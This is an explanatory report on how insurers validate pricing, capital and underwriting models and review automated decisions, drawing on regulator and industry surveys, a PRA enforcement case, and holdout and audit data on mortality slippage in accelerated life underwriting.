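# Small teams overseeing automated decisions: the evidence from insurance model risk management

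## How insurers automate decisions and who checks them

Model risk management is the policies, roles and checks a firm uses to limit the harm from wrong or misused models. A model is a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, a score or a decision. Insurers use models to set prices, accept or refuse applicants, settle claims and calculate how much money to hold in reserve. One model can decide hundreds of thousands of cases a year while a few employees oversee it.

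Insurers used models long before they had formal programmes for checking them. PwC's *Model risk management 2.0* (2019) reports a survey of 58 US insurers. The first of their formal programmes dated from 2010, and nearly 60% of the insurers had one by the end of 2016. Many insurers took their definition of a model from guidance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had written for banks.

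### Where models decide and where they advise

Insurers start with pricing. A model estimates the cost of covering a given kind of customer, staff turn the estimates into rates, and software applies the rates to every quote. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to accept an applicant and on what terms. For life insurance, that usually means putting the person in a risk class, which fixes the premium. When a customer claims, models may route the file, estimate the loss, look for signs of fraud, or approve or refuse payment. US health insurers also make many decisions before treatment through prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer to cover the treatment and the insurer agrees or declines.

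Reserves and capital are less visible to customers. Reserves are the money an insurer sets aside for claims it expects to pay on policies it has already sold, and capital is the money it holds in case claims turn out worse than expected. A reserving model produces a figure for a whole block of policies rather than a decision about an individual customer, so an error in the model applies to every policy in the block. An actuary (a specialist in the mathematics of insurance risk) takes responsibility for the figure.

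Insurers automate some functions more than others. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, asked life insurers to classify each model by its role in decisions. "Automation" meant the model runs without human intervention, "augmentation" meant it suggests an answer to a person who decides, and "support" meant it provides information without suggesting an answer. According to the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, companies using or considering models for pricing assumptions listed 5 under automation, 24 under augmentation and 17 under support. For approving or denying applicants, the counts were 29, 11 and 4. So life insurers mostly used pricing models to suggest answers to people and underwriting models to decide without human intervention. The labels are rough, though, because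 companies also put 11 of the 38 models that feed "non-automated" approvals under automation.

Claims are a more important use of AI in other lines of business. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compared four NAIC surveys and found that 80% of car insurers and 60% of home insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for claims, more often to help a human decide than to replace one. The NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) found that 62% of health insurers had a model in production for claims and 29% had one for prior authorization.

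The distinction between deciding and advising matters because a firm can escape scrutiny by placing a person after the model. In December 2025 the ACLI, a life insurers' trade association, proposed that a new examination tool exclude algorithms that make no autonomous decisions. Minutes from the NAIC (2026) show that regulators refused, reasoning that such systems still influence what people decide. Their concern is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

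### Checking a model and checking its decisions

In validation, people who did not build a model check that it is sound and fit for its use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 text that insurers had borrowed from, divides this work into three parts. Validators examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. They compare its outputs with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis. They also keep monitoring it, because customers, products and markets change while the model stays the same. For actuaries, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* adds techniques such as running the model on data its builders withheld from it, or on the conditions of a past period to see whether its output is close to the actual results.

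A firm keeps a register of its models, called a model inventory, to track what needs validating. It records each model's owner, uses and validation results. The staff who build and use the models are the first line of defense. A separate risk staff, which usually includes the validators, is the second line and checks the first line's work. Internal audit is the third line and examines whether the other two do their jobs.

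The Federal Reserve ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review, regardless of where the reviewers sit in the organisation. It asks that the people who challenge a model have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. Expertise may not be enough when a model comes from outside the insurer, because the vendor may keep its code and data private. In the NAIC survey, life insurers gave the origin of 52 models for automated approval or denial, of which 28 came from third parties.

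Reviewers, unlike validators, examine individual decisions, such as whether to accept an applicant or refuse a claim. (In *Guideline E-23*, Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), uses "model reviewer" to mean a validator.) Each can find faults that the other will miss. If a life insurer's model assumes death rates 10% too low, a reviewer could read a thousand files and find every one in order, because each applicant was placed in the class that the rules prescribe. Only a comparison of expected with actual deaths across the whole block of policies would show the fault. If the model is right but the billing software drops its discount for customers who renew by telephone, the validation report would be clean and those customers would still pay too much. The Federal Reserve says more generally that a sound model with accurate outputs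 can carry high risk if a firm misapplies it.

### Four measures of review

People who ask whether an insurer has enough oversight tend to ask for a ratio, and at least four are in circulation.

- Models per validator: the number of models in the inventory divided by the number of people who validate them.
- Decisions per reviewer: the number of automated decisions in a year divided by the number of people who examine decisions.
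- Sampling fraction: the share of automated decisions that a person examines at all.
- Time per decision: how long that person spends on each one examined.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 100 models, 1 million automated decisions a year and ten overseers. Each overseer has 1,600 working hours a year for the task, and a careful review of one file takes 30 minutes. The firm can assign all ten to validating models, all ten to reviewing decisions, or five to each.

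| Measure | All ten validate | Five validate, five review | All ten review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models per validator | 10 | 20 | no validators |
| Decisions per reviewer per year | no reviewers | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Sampling fraction, at 30 minutes a file | 0% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Time per decision, if reviewers must see every one | none | 29 seconds | 58 seconds |

If all ten staff validate models, each model gets 160 hours of a validator's time a year, or four working weeks. A board would probably consider that generous, but no one would read any of the million decisions, including those that refuse a customer's application. If the team splits its time evenly between validating models and reviewing decisions, each model still gets two weeks a year, but 98.4% of decisions go unread.

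The last two measures constrain each other. If R reviewers each have H hours a year and the firm makes N decisions, then the sampling fraction f and the time t spent on each examined decision satisfy

f × t = (R × H) / N

Five reviewers working a total of 8,000 hours have an average of 28.8 seconds for each of 1 million decisions. The firm can have them examine 1.6% of decisions for half an hour each, 10% for just under five minutes, or all of them for 29 seconds. Under the last arrangement it can truthfully say that a person reviews every decision, though the same staff would leave nearly all decisions unseen under the first. An outsider therefore learns very little from the share of decisions reviewed or the time per review unless the firm reports both.

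The number of models per validator is also an imperfect measure because it depends partly on what the firm chooses to count as a model. The Federal Reserve's definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. OSFI's definition covers anything that applies "theoretical, empirical, judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques" to data, and OSFI deliberately kept it broad when firms asked for something narrower. PwC found that some insurers go further and count any algorithm that makes a business decision. If the invented insurer widened its definition and its inventory grew from 100 entries to 300, its ratio would rise from 10 models per validator to 30 without any change in what the software does or who watches it. The ratio also doesn't show how decisions are distributed among models. One of the original 100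 might make 900,000 of the million decisions.

Regulators also mostly count models. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, a draft questionnaire for examiners from late 2025, opens with a grid in which the insurer enters how many AI models it has in each area, how many affect consumers, how many could have a material financial effect and how many are new in the past year. The grid has no column for decisions or for the people who review them. An earlier version had a column for the number of consumer complaints resulting from AI systems, but the drafters removed it. The 2026 version, the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, still starts with the number of models. With only that grid and a headcount, an examiner could work out roughly the first row of the table above, but none of the other three.

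### What it means for review to have worked

An outsider who had all four measures would know only how much effort went into oversight. Whether that effort worked depends on what it was meant to achieve, and people in insurance want at least four things from it.

They may want errors found. Suppose 1% of the invented insurer's decisions are wrong, or 10,000 a year. If five reviewers sample at random, about 160 of those errors will be in the files they open. Finding them is some success, but it does nothing for the other 9,840 unless somebody traces the cause and repairs the model or reopens similar cases. A second meaning of success is therefore that errors are corrected, and the number corrected can be very different from the number found.

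Appeals data from US health insurance give a rough sense of how many errors go uncorrected. Carroll (2025), in a presentation for state legislators who deal with insurance, cited figures from the health research organisation KFF on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that serve many older Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, so just under a tenth of all denials were reversed. If the other 88.3% were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 72% of all denials were errors that stood. That estimate is surely too high, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the figures do not show by how much. They also cover all denials, whether a model or a person made them. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, leaves out decisions nobody appealed, so it can be very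 high even when most errors are never corrected.

The third meaning is that losses stayed within what the insurer had priced for. A life insurer that stops asking some applicants for blood tests knows it will accept a few people on terms that are too good, and it can charge for that in advance. If the extra death claims cost less than the tests would have, the arrangement worked, even though some individual decisions were wrong and nobody corrected them.

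The fourth is avoiding harm to customers, which can conflict with the third. Wrongly refusing a claim reduces an insurer's losses, so a firm that watches only its loss figures would see an improvement.

The number of decisions per reviewer cannot show whether oversight works, because it leaves out most of what determines the result. Two insurers may each have 200,000 decisions per reviewer, while one's model errs once in 10,000 cases and the other's once in 20. Errors may be scattered at random, in which case a sample will pick them up in proportion, or they may come from a single bad assumption that every reviewer shares and so never questions. Reviewers may also lack the one document that would show a mistake, or see the mistake but have no power to reverse the decision. A very high number of decisions per reviewer does rule out some kinds of review, since nobody can read a medical file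 in a second or two. Below that level, one has to look at what the reviewers found and what happened next.

### Why insurance is a useful place to look

Insurance offers more evidence on overseeing automated decisions than most industries. Insurers handle large volumes of cases, and KFF counted nearly 50 million prior authorization requests to Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023 alone. Policies and claims leave written files, and courts and appeal bodies hear disputes over them. Public authorities can demand a firm's documents, and according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), US regulators are now making AI governance part of their examinations.

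However, insurers' records are incomplete. PwC found that insurers validating their older models for the first time often had little or no documentation, and that the results of past tests were usually missing, if they had ever existed. In the 2023 NAIC survey, 55 of 94 companies said they do not track which life policies they issued with AI and which after full underwriting, although NAIC staff thought it likely that many keep such a tally by other means. Cole and colleagues suggest that regulators give insurers more direction on documenting error rates, which implies that these rates are not yet reliably documented.

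How long insurers wait to learn whether a decision was right also varies widely. A car insurer learns within months whether its estimate of a repair was close. A life insurer that accepts a healthy 35-year-old may wait forty years to find out whether it chose the right risk class, and for most of that time there are few deaths to use in outcomes analysis. By the time the evidence is available, the people who built and approved the model have usually left, and the firm may have sold hundreds of thousands of policies on the same assumption.

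## How actuarial models are validated, and by how many people

An insurer cannot wait forty years to see whether a model was right, so it has to examine the model itself. Actuaries have a fairly settled routine for this, which is most developed for the internal models that many European insurers use to calculate their capital. Under Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers, a firm may use its own model instead of a standard formula if its supervisor approves. The model estimates how far the firm's own funds (roughly, its assets minus its liabilities) could fall over a year. The firm must hold enough capital to cover a loss expected only once in 200 years. If the software simulates 100,000 possible years, that loss is about the 500th worst result.

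Since October 2020, American actuaries have worked under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 (ASOP 56), which covers almost every kind of model, including those for pricing and reserves. It mostly lets actuaries choose which tests to run, whereas Solvency II requires several.

### The steps of a validation

Validators start by establishing what the model is for, because a model that is good enough for financial planning may be too coarse to set a price. They also have to decide which parts deserve the most effort. In its *Guidelines on the use of internal models* (2014), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) asks firms to validate each part in proportion to its materiality, meaning how much it could change the capital figure. Firms should also consider the parts in combination, since two modest risks can produce a large loss if they tend to occur together.

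The validator next checks the data. For a home insurer's storm model, this would mean comparing the number and value of houses in the model with the records in the policy system, and explaining any gap. Assumptions are harder to check because there may be no record to compare them with. The Actuarial Standards Board advises actuaries to consider the firm's own experience where it is relevant and reliable, and otherwise to use sources such as industry experience. It also asks them to judge the assumptions as a set. Five factors that are each 2% too optimistic may each look reasonable, but multiplied together they produce an error of about 10%.

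To test conceptual soundness, the validator asks whether the model's structure suits the risk. The builders may have grouped dissimilar policies together, or fitted the model so closely to past data that it predicts new cases badly. They may have left out customers' choices, such as cancelling a policy early. In capital models, the result depends heavily on how the builders link different risks. If they treat storm losses and investment losses as unrelated when the two sometimes coincide, the capital figure will be too low.

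The validator may then recalculate some or all of the results independently. For high-risk models, the consultancy Oliver Wyman's *Model Governance* (2019) lists both full replication, in which the validator rebuilds the model separately, and recalculation of a sample. For a sample, the validator might calculate the results for twenty policies in a separate spreadsheet and compare them with the model's. Both methods can expose a wrong formula or a reference to the wrong table, but neither will expose a wrong assumption that the validator also uses.

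Back-testing, a form of outcomes analysis, can expose a wrong assumption. Under Article 242 of the Solvency II regulation, which EIOPA publishes as *Validation tools*, insurers must test their results and key assumptions against experience at least once a year and find the reason for any significant divergence. This works poorly for the capital figure itself. If the model is right, the chance of seeing at least one loss beyond the 1-in-200 level in 20 years is

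1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10%

If such losses are really twice as likely, the chance is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A firm whose model put the probability of disaster at half its true value would still see no sign of the error in 82% of 20-year periods. Validators can back-test ordinary outcomes, such as whether claims exceed the model's 1-in-10 level about once a decade, but then they have to extrapolate from ordinary years to extreme ones.

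Sensitivity tests partly make up for this. The validator changes one assumption at a time and records how far the result moves. If a key assumption has a large effect on the capital requirement, Solvency II requires the firm to explain the reason for the effect and how its managers take it into account. Stress tests apply one or more severe events. In a reverse stress test, the validator starts from the firm's failure and works back to the most probable events that would cause it. The firm must also run the model repeatedly on the same inputs to check that the result is stable, because a model that relies on random simulation gives a slightly different result each time.

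In an analysis of change, the validator breaks down the difference between this year's result and last year's. Suppose a capital requirement rises from £500 million to £560 million. If growth in the business explains £30 million and updated assumptions explain £20 million, the remaining £10 million is unexplained and may indicate an error. ASOP 56 includes this kind of reconciliation among the tests an actuary may use.

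The validators then write up their findings and give an overall opinion, and the main participants sign off the report. EIOPA wants firms to decide in advance which findings must go to more senior people, and to keep that reporting route independent of the model's builders. It also asks firms to state the circumstances in which the validation would be ineffective.

After sign-off, the firm sets a date for the next validation of each part of the model and lists events that would bring that date forward, such as changes to the model. EIOPA has firms compare the current model with the last version their supervisor approved, so that several minor changes can together count as a major one.

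### What the rules require on independence

Under ASOP 56, an actuary "may consider" asking another qualified professional to review a model, depending on its nature and complexity, but is not required to. The actuary responsible for the work, who may also have built the model, must test it and validate its output. An insurer whose actuaries meet the standard may therefore have no independent validators. An insurer that wants to require them has to draw on another source, such as the Federal Reserve's guidance for banks.

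Solvency II is stricter. Article 241, which EIOPA publishes as *Model validation process*, requires validators to be "free from influence" from the people who develop and operate the model. To assess whether they are, the insurer considers its own employees' responsibilities and whom they report to, and for outside validators, how it pays them and what other work they do for it. A consultancy that hopes to win the contract for next year's model has a reason to be lenient when it validates the current one.

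The risk-management function must ensure that validation is independent, but it may let other parties carry out specific tasks. Asked how firms can perform validation, EIOPA wrote that the validator has to assess the developer's own assessment. A capital team can therefore run a back-test and give the results to a validator, who judges whether the test was sound and whether the conclusion follows. The validation's independence then depends on how hard the validator questions material that the developers chose and prepared.

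Neither ASOP 56 nor these EU provisions set a minimum number of validators, and supervisors leave firms to decide how many they need.

### How many models each person covers

The consultancies Deloitte and LCP have asked insurers about their resources for model validation. Both firms sell validation services, so they benefit if insurers decide their own teams are too small or need outside help. That interest is less likely to bias the firms' counts of models and staff than their recommendations.

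Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) covers 49 insurers in Europe and South Africa, surveyed between July and September 2025. For each size of firm, dividing the average number of models by the average number of full-time model risk management staff gives a rough number of models per staff member.

| Insurer's balance sheet | Average models in inventory | Quarter with fewest models | Quarter with most models | Average full-time staff | Implied models per person |
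|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under €30 billion) | 18 | up to 11 | 23 or more | about 8 | 2 |
| Medium (€30–100 billion) | 108 | up to 24 | over 120 | about 9 | 12 |
| Large (over €100 billion) | 188 | up to 89 | over 250 | 17 | 11 |

Medium insurers have six times as many models as small ones but only about one more person to oversee them. Large insurers have more staff, but about the same number of models per person as medium insurers.

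These ratios are only rough, because the ratio of two averages can differ a lot from the ratio at any one firm. For example, if one medium insurer had 20 models and 10 staff and another had 196 models and 8 staff, the averages would be 108 models and 9 staff, or 12 models per person. But the first firm would have 2 models per person and the second more than 24. The spread in the survey is wide enough for this to matter. The large-insurer figures also come from at most 11 firms.

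The inventories are also incomplete. Just under half of the insurers have an inventory, and only 42% of those say it includes at least three quarters of their models. If the average medium insurer's 108 entries were three quarters of its total, it would have 144 models, or 16 per person. Firms also differ in what they count, because 41% have no organisation-wide definition of a model and about half of the rest wrote their own. Deloitte advises caution in comparing the counts.

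The staff figures probably overstate the number of validators, because the people who work on model risk also maintain inventories, write policies and report to the board. If so, the number of models per validator is higher than the table suggests.

Even so, the ratios give an idea of how thorough validation can be. A validation project typically takes six months, according to Oliver Wyman. If two people worked on it full time, it would take one person-year, so a team of nine would need twelve years to validate 108 models this way. Such a team has to give most of its models a much lighter check, so the initial judgment about materiality is one of the most important steps in the process.

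Insurers also apply the process unevenly. Of the firms that used models to calculate capital for insurance risk, 87% included them in their model risk framework. Among firms that used the other types, the share was 70% for pricing and underwriting models and 50% for claims and expense models. So the models closest to decisions about individual customers are less likely to get a formal check than those that calculate capital for the whole firm.

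Insurers are less confident about governing AI. Of the 57% that use AI or machine learning, only 15% consider their framework fully adequate to govern it, while another 77% consider it adequate to some extent. The 15% is about four firms, so the fall from 19% in 2023 is little evidence of a real decline. Two thirds of the insurers using AI have added procedures for these models, up from 40% in 2023, but fewer than half include the models in their model risk framework. Half say a main problem in validating the models is that they are complex and hard to interpret.

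### Who does the work

LCP's *Market Insights Report* (July 2025) covers only capital models, and 88% of the firms it surveyed use a model that a Solvency II or UK supervisor has approved. Most firms combine several groups to validate their models. The most common is the broader capital team, which 63% of firms use, while 55% use the risk function and 43% use outside providers. Only a third have a dedicated internal validation team.

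Who validates models varies with the size of the insurer. At firms with more than $3.5 billion of annual premiums, the first line, which is the part of the business that builds and uses the models, performs about 56% of validation activity on average, even though these firms can best afford a separate team. At medium-sized firms, the first line performs 32% and outside providers perform 17%, the highest outside share for any size of firm. Some first-line validators may have had no role in building the model they check, because the first line also includes underwriting and reserving staff.

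Validators are short of time and people. Tight timescales and resource constraints were the most common difficulties, each cited by 59% of firms. Validators usually come last in the process, so earlier delays leave them less time. If a data provider is late, the capital team finishes late, and the validators still have to meet the regulator's deadline. Nearly a third of firms also cited late changes to the model's results, which may force validators to repeat tests.

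Validators put some of their effort into work that may uncover few problems. Reporting was among the most demanding parts of validation for 63% of firms, ahead of analysis of change at 43% and sensitivity testing at 41%. Validating market risk took a lot of time at 31% of firms, although market risk typically contributes less than 10% of the capital requirement. One respondent described regulatory validation as a long checklist and said it would be more useful to examine fewer things in more depth. Only 18% of firms use automation or other advanced tools in capital modelling or validation.

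Validators are also hard to hire. In LCP's *Optimising capital model validation resourcing in 2024* (2024), a review of 39 firms, 56% agreed that there were too few suitable candidates for validation jobs. The recruitment firm Eames Consulting, which helped run the review, said it was three times as likely to fill a job in reserving, pricing or capital as one in validation or risk. A recruiter and a consultancy have reasons to stress a shortage, but the claim is consistent with the heavy use of capital teams for validation. LCP advised that future validators should not work in the capital team or close to the model, although most firms in its 2025 figures do use the capital team. It also said that one internal team is unlikely to validate the same model robustly for many years running.

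### Whether independence survives

Validators can end up defending a model when its developers supply much of the evidence. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers in the UK, saw this before Solvency II took effect. Its *Observations of internal model validation* (2015) reported that firms had not clearly separated validation from the justification developers must give as they build a model. Validators tended to work upwards from individual modelling choices and ask why each was reasonable and defensible. The PRA concluded that this did not adequately meet the aims of validation or help boards understand the model. It wanted validators to concentrate on the assumptions and expert judgments that materially affected the result.

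The best documented example since then concerns the profit insurers expect from underwriting. Managers use business plans to set targets, so the plans are often ambitious, but a capital model needs a realistic estimate. If an insurer copies the target into its model, the model will show smaller losses in bad years and the firm will hold less capital.

In a simplified example, an insurer has £750 million of premiums left after expenses and expects £700 million of claims, for a profit of £50 million. In a 1-in-200 year claims reach £950 million, so it loses £200 million and must hold that much capital. Its planners then lower their forecast of claims by 5%, and the model scales all possible claims down in proportion. Expected profit rises by £35 million, to £85 million. Modelled claims in the 1-in-200 year fall to £902.5 million, so the capital requirement falls by £47.5 million even though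 the insurer's actual risk is unchanged.

The PRA reviewed how insurers handled this assumption in the first half of 2023. Curtis (2023), in *2023 Thematic review of expected underwriting profit allowed for in Internal Models*, reported that some firms had tried to remove the optimism from their business plans, while others used the plan's figures in the model without adjustment. Only a few had adequately tested how much the capital requirement would change if the profit assumption was too high. At some firms the risk function had already identified optimism in the business plan, but the PRA found limited evidence that anyone had considered this when validating the model.

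People outside the capital team at these firms suspected a problem, but their suspicion apparently had little effect on the validation. More second-line staff would not necessarily have helped, because someone still had to bring the risk function's view into the validation and insist on a test. The PRA had raised similar concerns in 2018 and did so again in January 2026. LCP's *Dear CEO PRA letter priorities are well judged as market conditions soften* (2026) reported the PRA's warning that it may take further action against firms whose internal models assume overly optimistic profits.

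Validators can therefore be independent on paper and still offer weak challenge. The PRA's evidence suggests that supervisors should ask how validators handled the most important assumption, as well as which part of the firm they work in. It does not show that first-line validators perform worse than separate teams, because Curtis did not compare firms by who did their validation.

### Whether validation finds material errors

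The Deloitte and LCP surveys measure models, staff and effort, but not the number of errors that validators found. LCP's most relevant question was about the reasons for major model changes planned over the next two years, and at most 14% of firms cited validation findings or feedback from the board. A low figure could mean that the models are sound, that validators miss faults, or that the faults they find need only small changes.

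Banking provides stronger evidence that checking can find large errors. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank ran 200 on-site investigations of capital models at 65 banks. Supervisors had already approved these models, and the banks were supposed to validate them regularly. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), the investigators reported more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. The ECB estimated that the resulting limits and model changes would raise risk-weighted assets, which determine a bank's capital requirement, by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models concerned.

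Some of those findings arose because national authorities had read the rules differently in the past, so not all were errors that a bank's validators should have caught. The ECB also concluded that banks could keep using their models, sometimes with restrictions. But it found weaknesses in the banks' internal validation functions and said these needed strengthening. Outside investigators with the time, expertise and authority to examine a model closely found material problems that remained after the banks' own checks. There is no comparable count for insurers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to them.

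A working group of the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, reviews the actuarial reports that life insurers file on their reserves, including the investment returns insurers assume when testing whether those reserves are adequate. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators*, the group considered the return assumptions of about 10% of insurers to be outliers. The share of insurers reporting a net spread above 3% on collateralised loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of company loans, fell from 38% in 2023 filings to 17% a year later. Market conditions may explain part of the drop, but insurers also knew that the regulators were comparing their assumptions with those of other insurers, which an internal validator can rarely do.

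A recent enforcement case shows how an error can get past many people. It concerned an accounting calculation rather than the validation of a capital model, but the checks involved are similar. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2026), U K Insurance Limited, the main underwriter of the Direct Line group, agreed in January 2023 to pass 10% of its premiums and losses to two reinsurers. Its staff then counted part of the resulting asset twice. The mistake overstated the firm's own funds by about £19.7 million in the first quarter and by £99.9 million at the end of the year. The firm reported capital worth 170% of its requirement when the true figure was 161%.

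The firm repeated the error in five consecutive quarterly reports. An executive committee discussed the incorrect figures, and the audit committee and the board received them. Before the arrangement went live, a finance risk team had done a "light touch review" and noted that it had not given full assurance. In August 2023 senior staff asked colleagues to double-check the item that was wrong. The check missed the error, and the minutes of the committee's next meeting do not mention the matter.

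In April 2023, consultants told the firm that its finance and actuarial teams depended on a few knowledgeable people, and that in some controls it could no longer have one person prepare a figure and another review it. The PRA concluded that staff shortages contributed to inadequate controls, and fined the firm £10.6 million after a 50% discount for early cooperation.

The firm discovered the error through an informal analysis of change. At the end of July 2024, a committee member looked at the half-year results and asked why own funds had not risen more. Staff investigated and found that the earlier figures had been too high. The latest figures were correct because the finance team had unknowingly removed the double-counted item when it simplified its accounting a few months before. Until then, the committee's reports had not itemised the causes of changes in own funds or compared the capital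 ratio with the level the firm should have expected.

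## Life insurance without medical exams: auditing a few per cent of decisions

Individual decisions need checking as well as the model that makes them. US life insurers do this in accelerated underwriting, where they accept some applicants without the usual medical exam and laboratory tests. Death claims may be decades away, so rather than wait for them, many insurers gather extra medical evidence on a few per cent of applicants and compare the result with the original decision.

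### How applicants skip the tests

In full underwriting, an examiner measures the applicant's weight and blood pressure and takes blood and urine samples. An underwriter, the employee who assesses the risk, then chooses a risk class. Accelerated programmes are open to applicants within set limits on age and amount of cover. *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023), a survey of 24 life insurers for the Society of Actuaries, found that the most common limits were ages 18 to 60 and $100,000 to $1 million.

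The insurer collects the applicant's answers, prescription history, driving record and any information other insurers have shared through a common database. An algorithm uses these data to decide whether the applicant may skip the tests and, in most programmes, which risk class to offer. Applicants who may not skip the tests go through full underwriting. In 2022 insurers expected, on average, 59% of applications to be eligible and 46% of the eligible ones to qualify to skip the tests. The 2019 figures were 51% and 32%. These figures imply that roughly a quarter of all applicants would skip the tests in 2022, up from about a sixth in 2019.

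Underwriters still handle many accelerated applications. In 2021, insurers on average handled 18% of eligible applications with neither tests nor an underwriter, and another 37% with an underwriter but no tests. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covers 30 insurers, only about 12% of all applications qualified for a fully automated path. But unless the insurer orders medical records, the underwriter on an accelerated case has much the same data as the algorithm.

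### Holdouts before the offer, audits after the sale

Insurers use two kinds of random check. One uses random holdouts, who are applicants who qualified to skip the tests but were randomly picked for full underwriting before being offered cover. Insurers might pick every tenth or every twenty-fifth applicant who qualifies, and one insurer in the survey took every tenth case below $1 million and every fifth above it. The applicant gives blood and urine, and an underwriter chooses a risk class using the full evidence. The insurer then offers cover on those terms, which corrects any error in that case.

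To learn anything about the algorithm, the insurer also has to record the class the algorithm would have assigned. According to Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market*, some insurers do not record this. An insurer that picks holdouts from all eligible applicants at the start can test each of its screening tools, while picking only from applicants the algorithm has accepted gives a cleaner estimate of the errors that remain. Munich Re, which insures insurers, recommends the second method for firms that cannot do both.

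A post-issue audit takes place once the policy is in force and doesn't require the customer to take any tests. The insurer requests a statement from the customer's doctor or, increasingly, electronic health records, which may come from several providers. An underwriter reads the statement or records and decides which class the customer should have been in.

If the audit shows that the customer should have been declined, the insurer may rescind the policy, cancelling it as if it had never existed. Of 15 insurers that audit, 5 told Klein and Li they rescind in all such cases and 10 in some. The only grounds they gave were false or missing information from the applicant. If the applicant answered honestly and the algorithm made the mistake, the policy presumably stays in force at the wrong price.

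Insurers also run targeted audits, for example on policies sold by an agent they distrust. These audits find more errors per file, but they cannot show how common errors are among ordinary cases.

After either kind of random check, the insurer can tighten its rules, buy another source of data or raise its prices. But Munich Re's *Random holdouts* (2026) reports that some insurers run holdouts without any clear process for acting on the findings. It argues that holdouts measure errors and that insurers are wrong to treat them as protection against bad risks.

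### From disagreements to extra deaths

Insurers summarise the errors as mortality slippage, the extra expected deaths caused by putting applicants in too favourable a risk class. They begin with a table that compares the two classes for each person checked. In this invented example, an insurer has held out 300 applicants:

| Accelerated class | Full underwriting: preferred | Full underwriting: standard | Full underwriting: declined | Total |
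|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 170 | 27 | 3 | 200 |
| Standard | 10 | 87 | 3 | 100 |

The insurer gives each class a relative mortality, say 80% for preferred, 120% for standard and 500% for people it would decline. It then adds these up twice, once for the accelerated classes and once for the classes from full underwriting:

accelerated: (200 × 0.8) + (100 × 1.2) = 280

full: (180 × 0.8) + (114 × 1.2) + (6 × 5) = 310.8

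slippage = 310.8 / 280 − 1 = 11%

The two methods agree on 257 of the 300 people, or 86%. If the algorithm had declined the six people it should have, slippage would be only 2.4%. Those six people, 2% of the cases, account for more than three quarters of the extra deaths, so the agreement rate is a poor guide to how serious the errors are.

The calculation treats full underwriting as the truth. It also combines two different problems, as Hu and Pickett of the reinsurer RGA point out in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates* (2026). When an insurer puts an acceptable customer in too good a class, it collects too little premium, but the number of deaths among its customers stays the same. It can offset the lost premium by tightening its criteria for the best classes. When it accepts someone it would have declined under full underwriting, more of its customers will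 die early. Hu and Pickett consider some of these missed declines unavoidable without the traditional tests. The cost of missed declines also depends on an assumption about how long such people live, and insurers have little experience of that because they do not follow the people they turn away.

### How many cases insurers check, and what they find

Klein and Li found that random holdouts fell from an average of 8% of eligible applications in 2019 to 4% in 2021 and 2022, mostly because one company cut its rate sharply. Post-issue audits stayed between 4% and 6%. Each average includes insurers that did no such checks. In 2021, 8 of 22 insurers had no holdouts and 9 of 20 did no audits. One insurer stopped its holdouts in 2020 and had done only limited audits since, because it was short of resources and the results so far were good.

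More recent figures are somewhat higher. Gen Re reports 2024 averages of 9% for holdouts, 11% for audits using doctors' statements and 11% for audits using electronic records. These averages cover only insurers that could give an estimate, so they do not necessarily show that the industry is checking more. Of the insurers surveyed, 59% used holdouts and 14% used no checks before or after issue. The surveys measure the fraction sampled but not how many underwriters do the checking, so they do not give the number of decisions per reviewer.

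Klein and Li also asked what the checks had found. The table shows the average holdout results from 15 insurers for 2022, for which the survey asked for expected figures. Klein and Li set the factors themselves, based on experience and judgment.

| Result of full underwriting | Share of holdouts | Mortality factor | Effect on slippage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better class | 8% | 75% | −2 |
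| Same class | 71% | 100% | 0 |
| Worse by up to two classes | 13% | 125% | +3.25 |
| Worse by more than two classes | 3% | 200% | +3 |
| Undisclosed smoker | 3% | 200% | +3 |
| Declined or postponed | 2% | 600% | +10 |

The total is about 17%, of which 10 percentage points come from the 2% of applicants who should have been declined or postponed. Results for individual insurers ranged from −4%, slightly better than full underwriting, to 70%.

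The 600% factor is probably a little high. PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings* (2026) matched the laboratory results of millions of insurance applicants with death records. Among applicants whose results alone would lead an underwriter to decline them, mortality was above PartnerRe's earlier estimate of 550% for some conditions and below it for others. Using 550% would reduce total slippage by only one point. Rounding makes a bigger difference, because a share reported as 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and missed declines could therefore contribute anywhere from 7.5 to 12.5 points.

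Reinsurers have larger datasets because they collect results from many clients. They also sell underwriting tools and advice, so they benefit if insurers worry about slippage. But they pay part of the claims, which gives them a reason to want accurate estimates.

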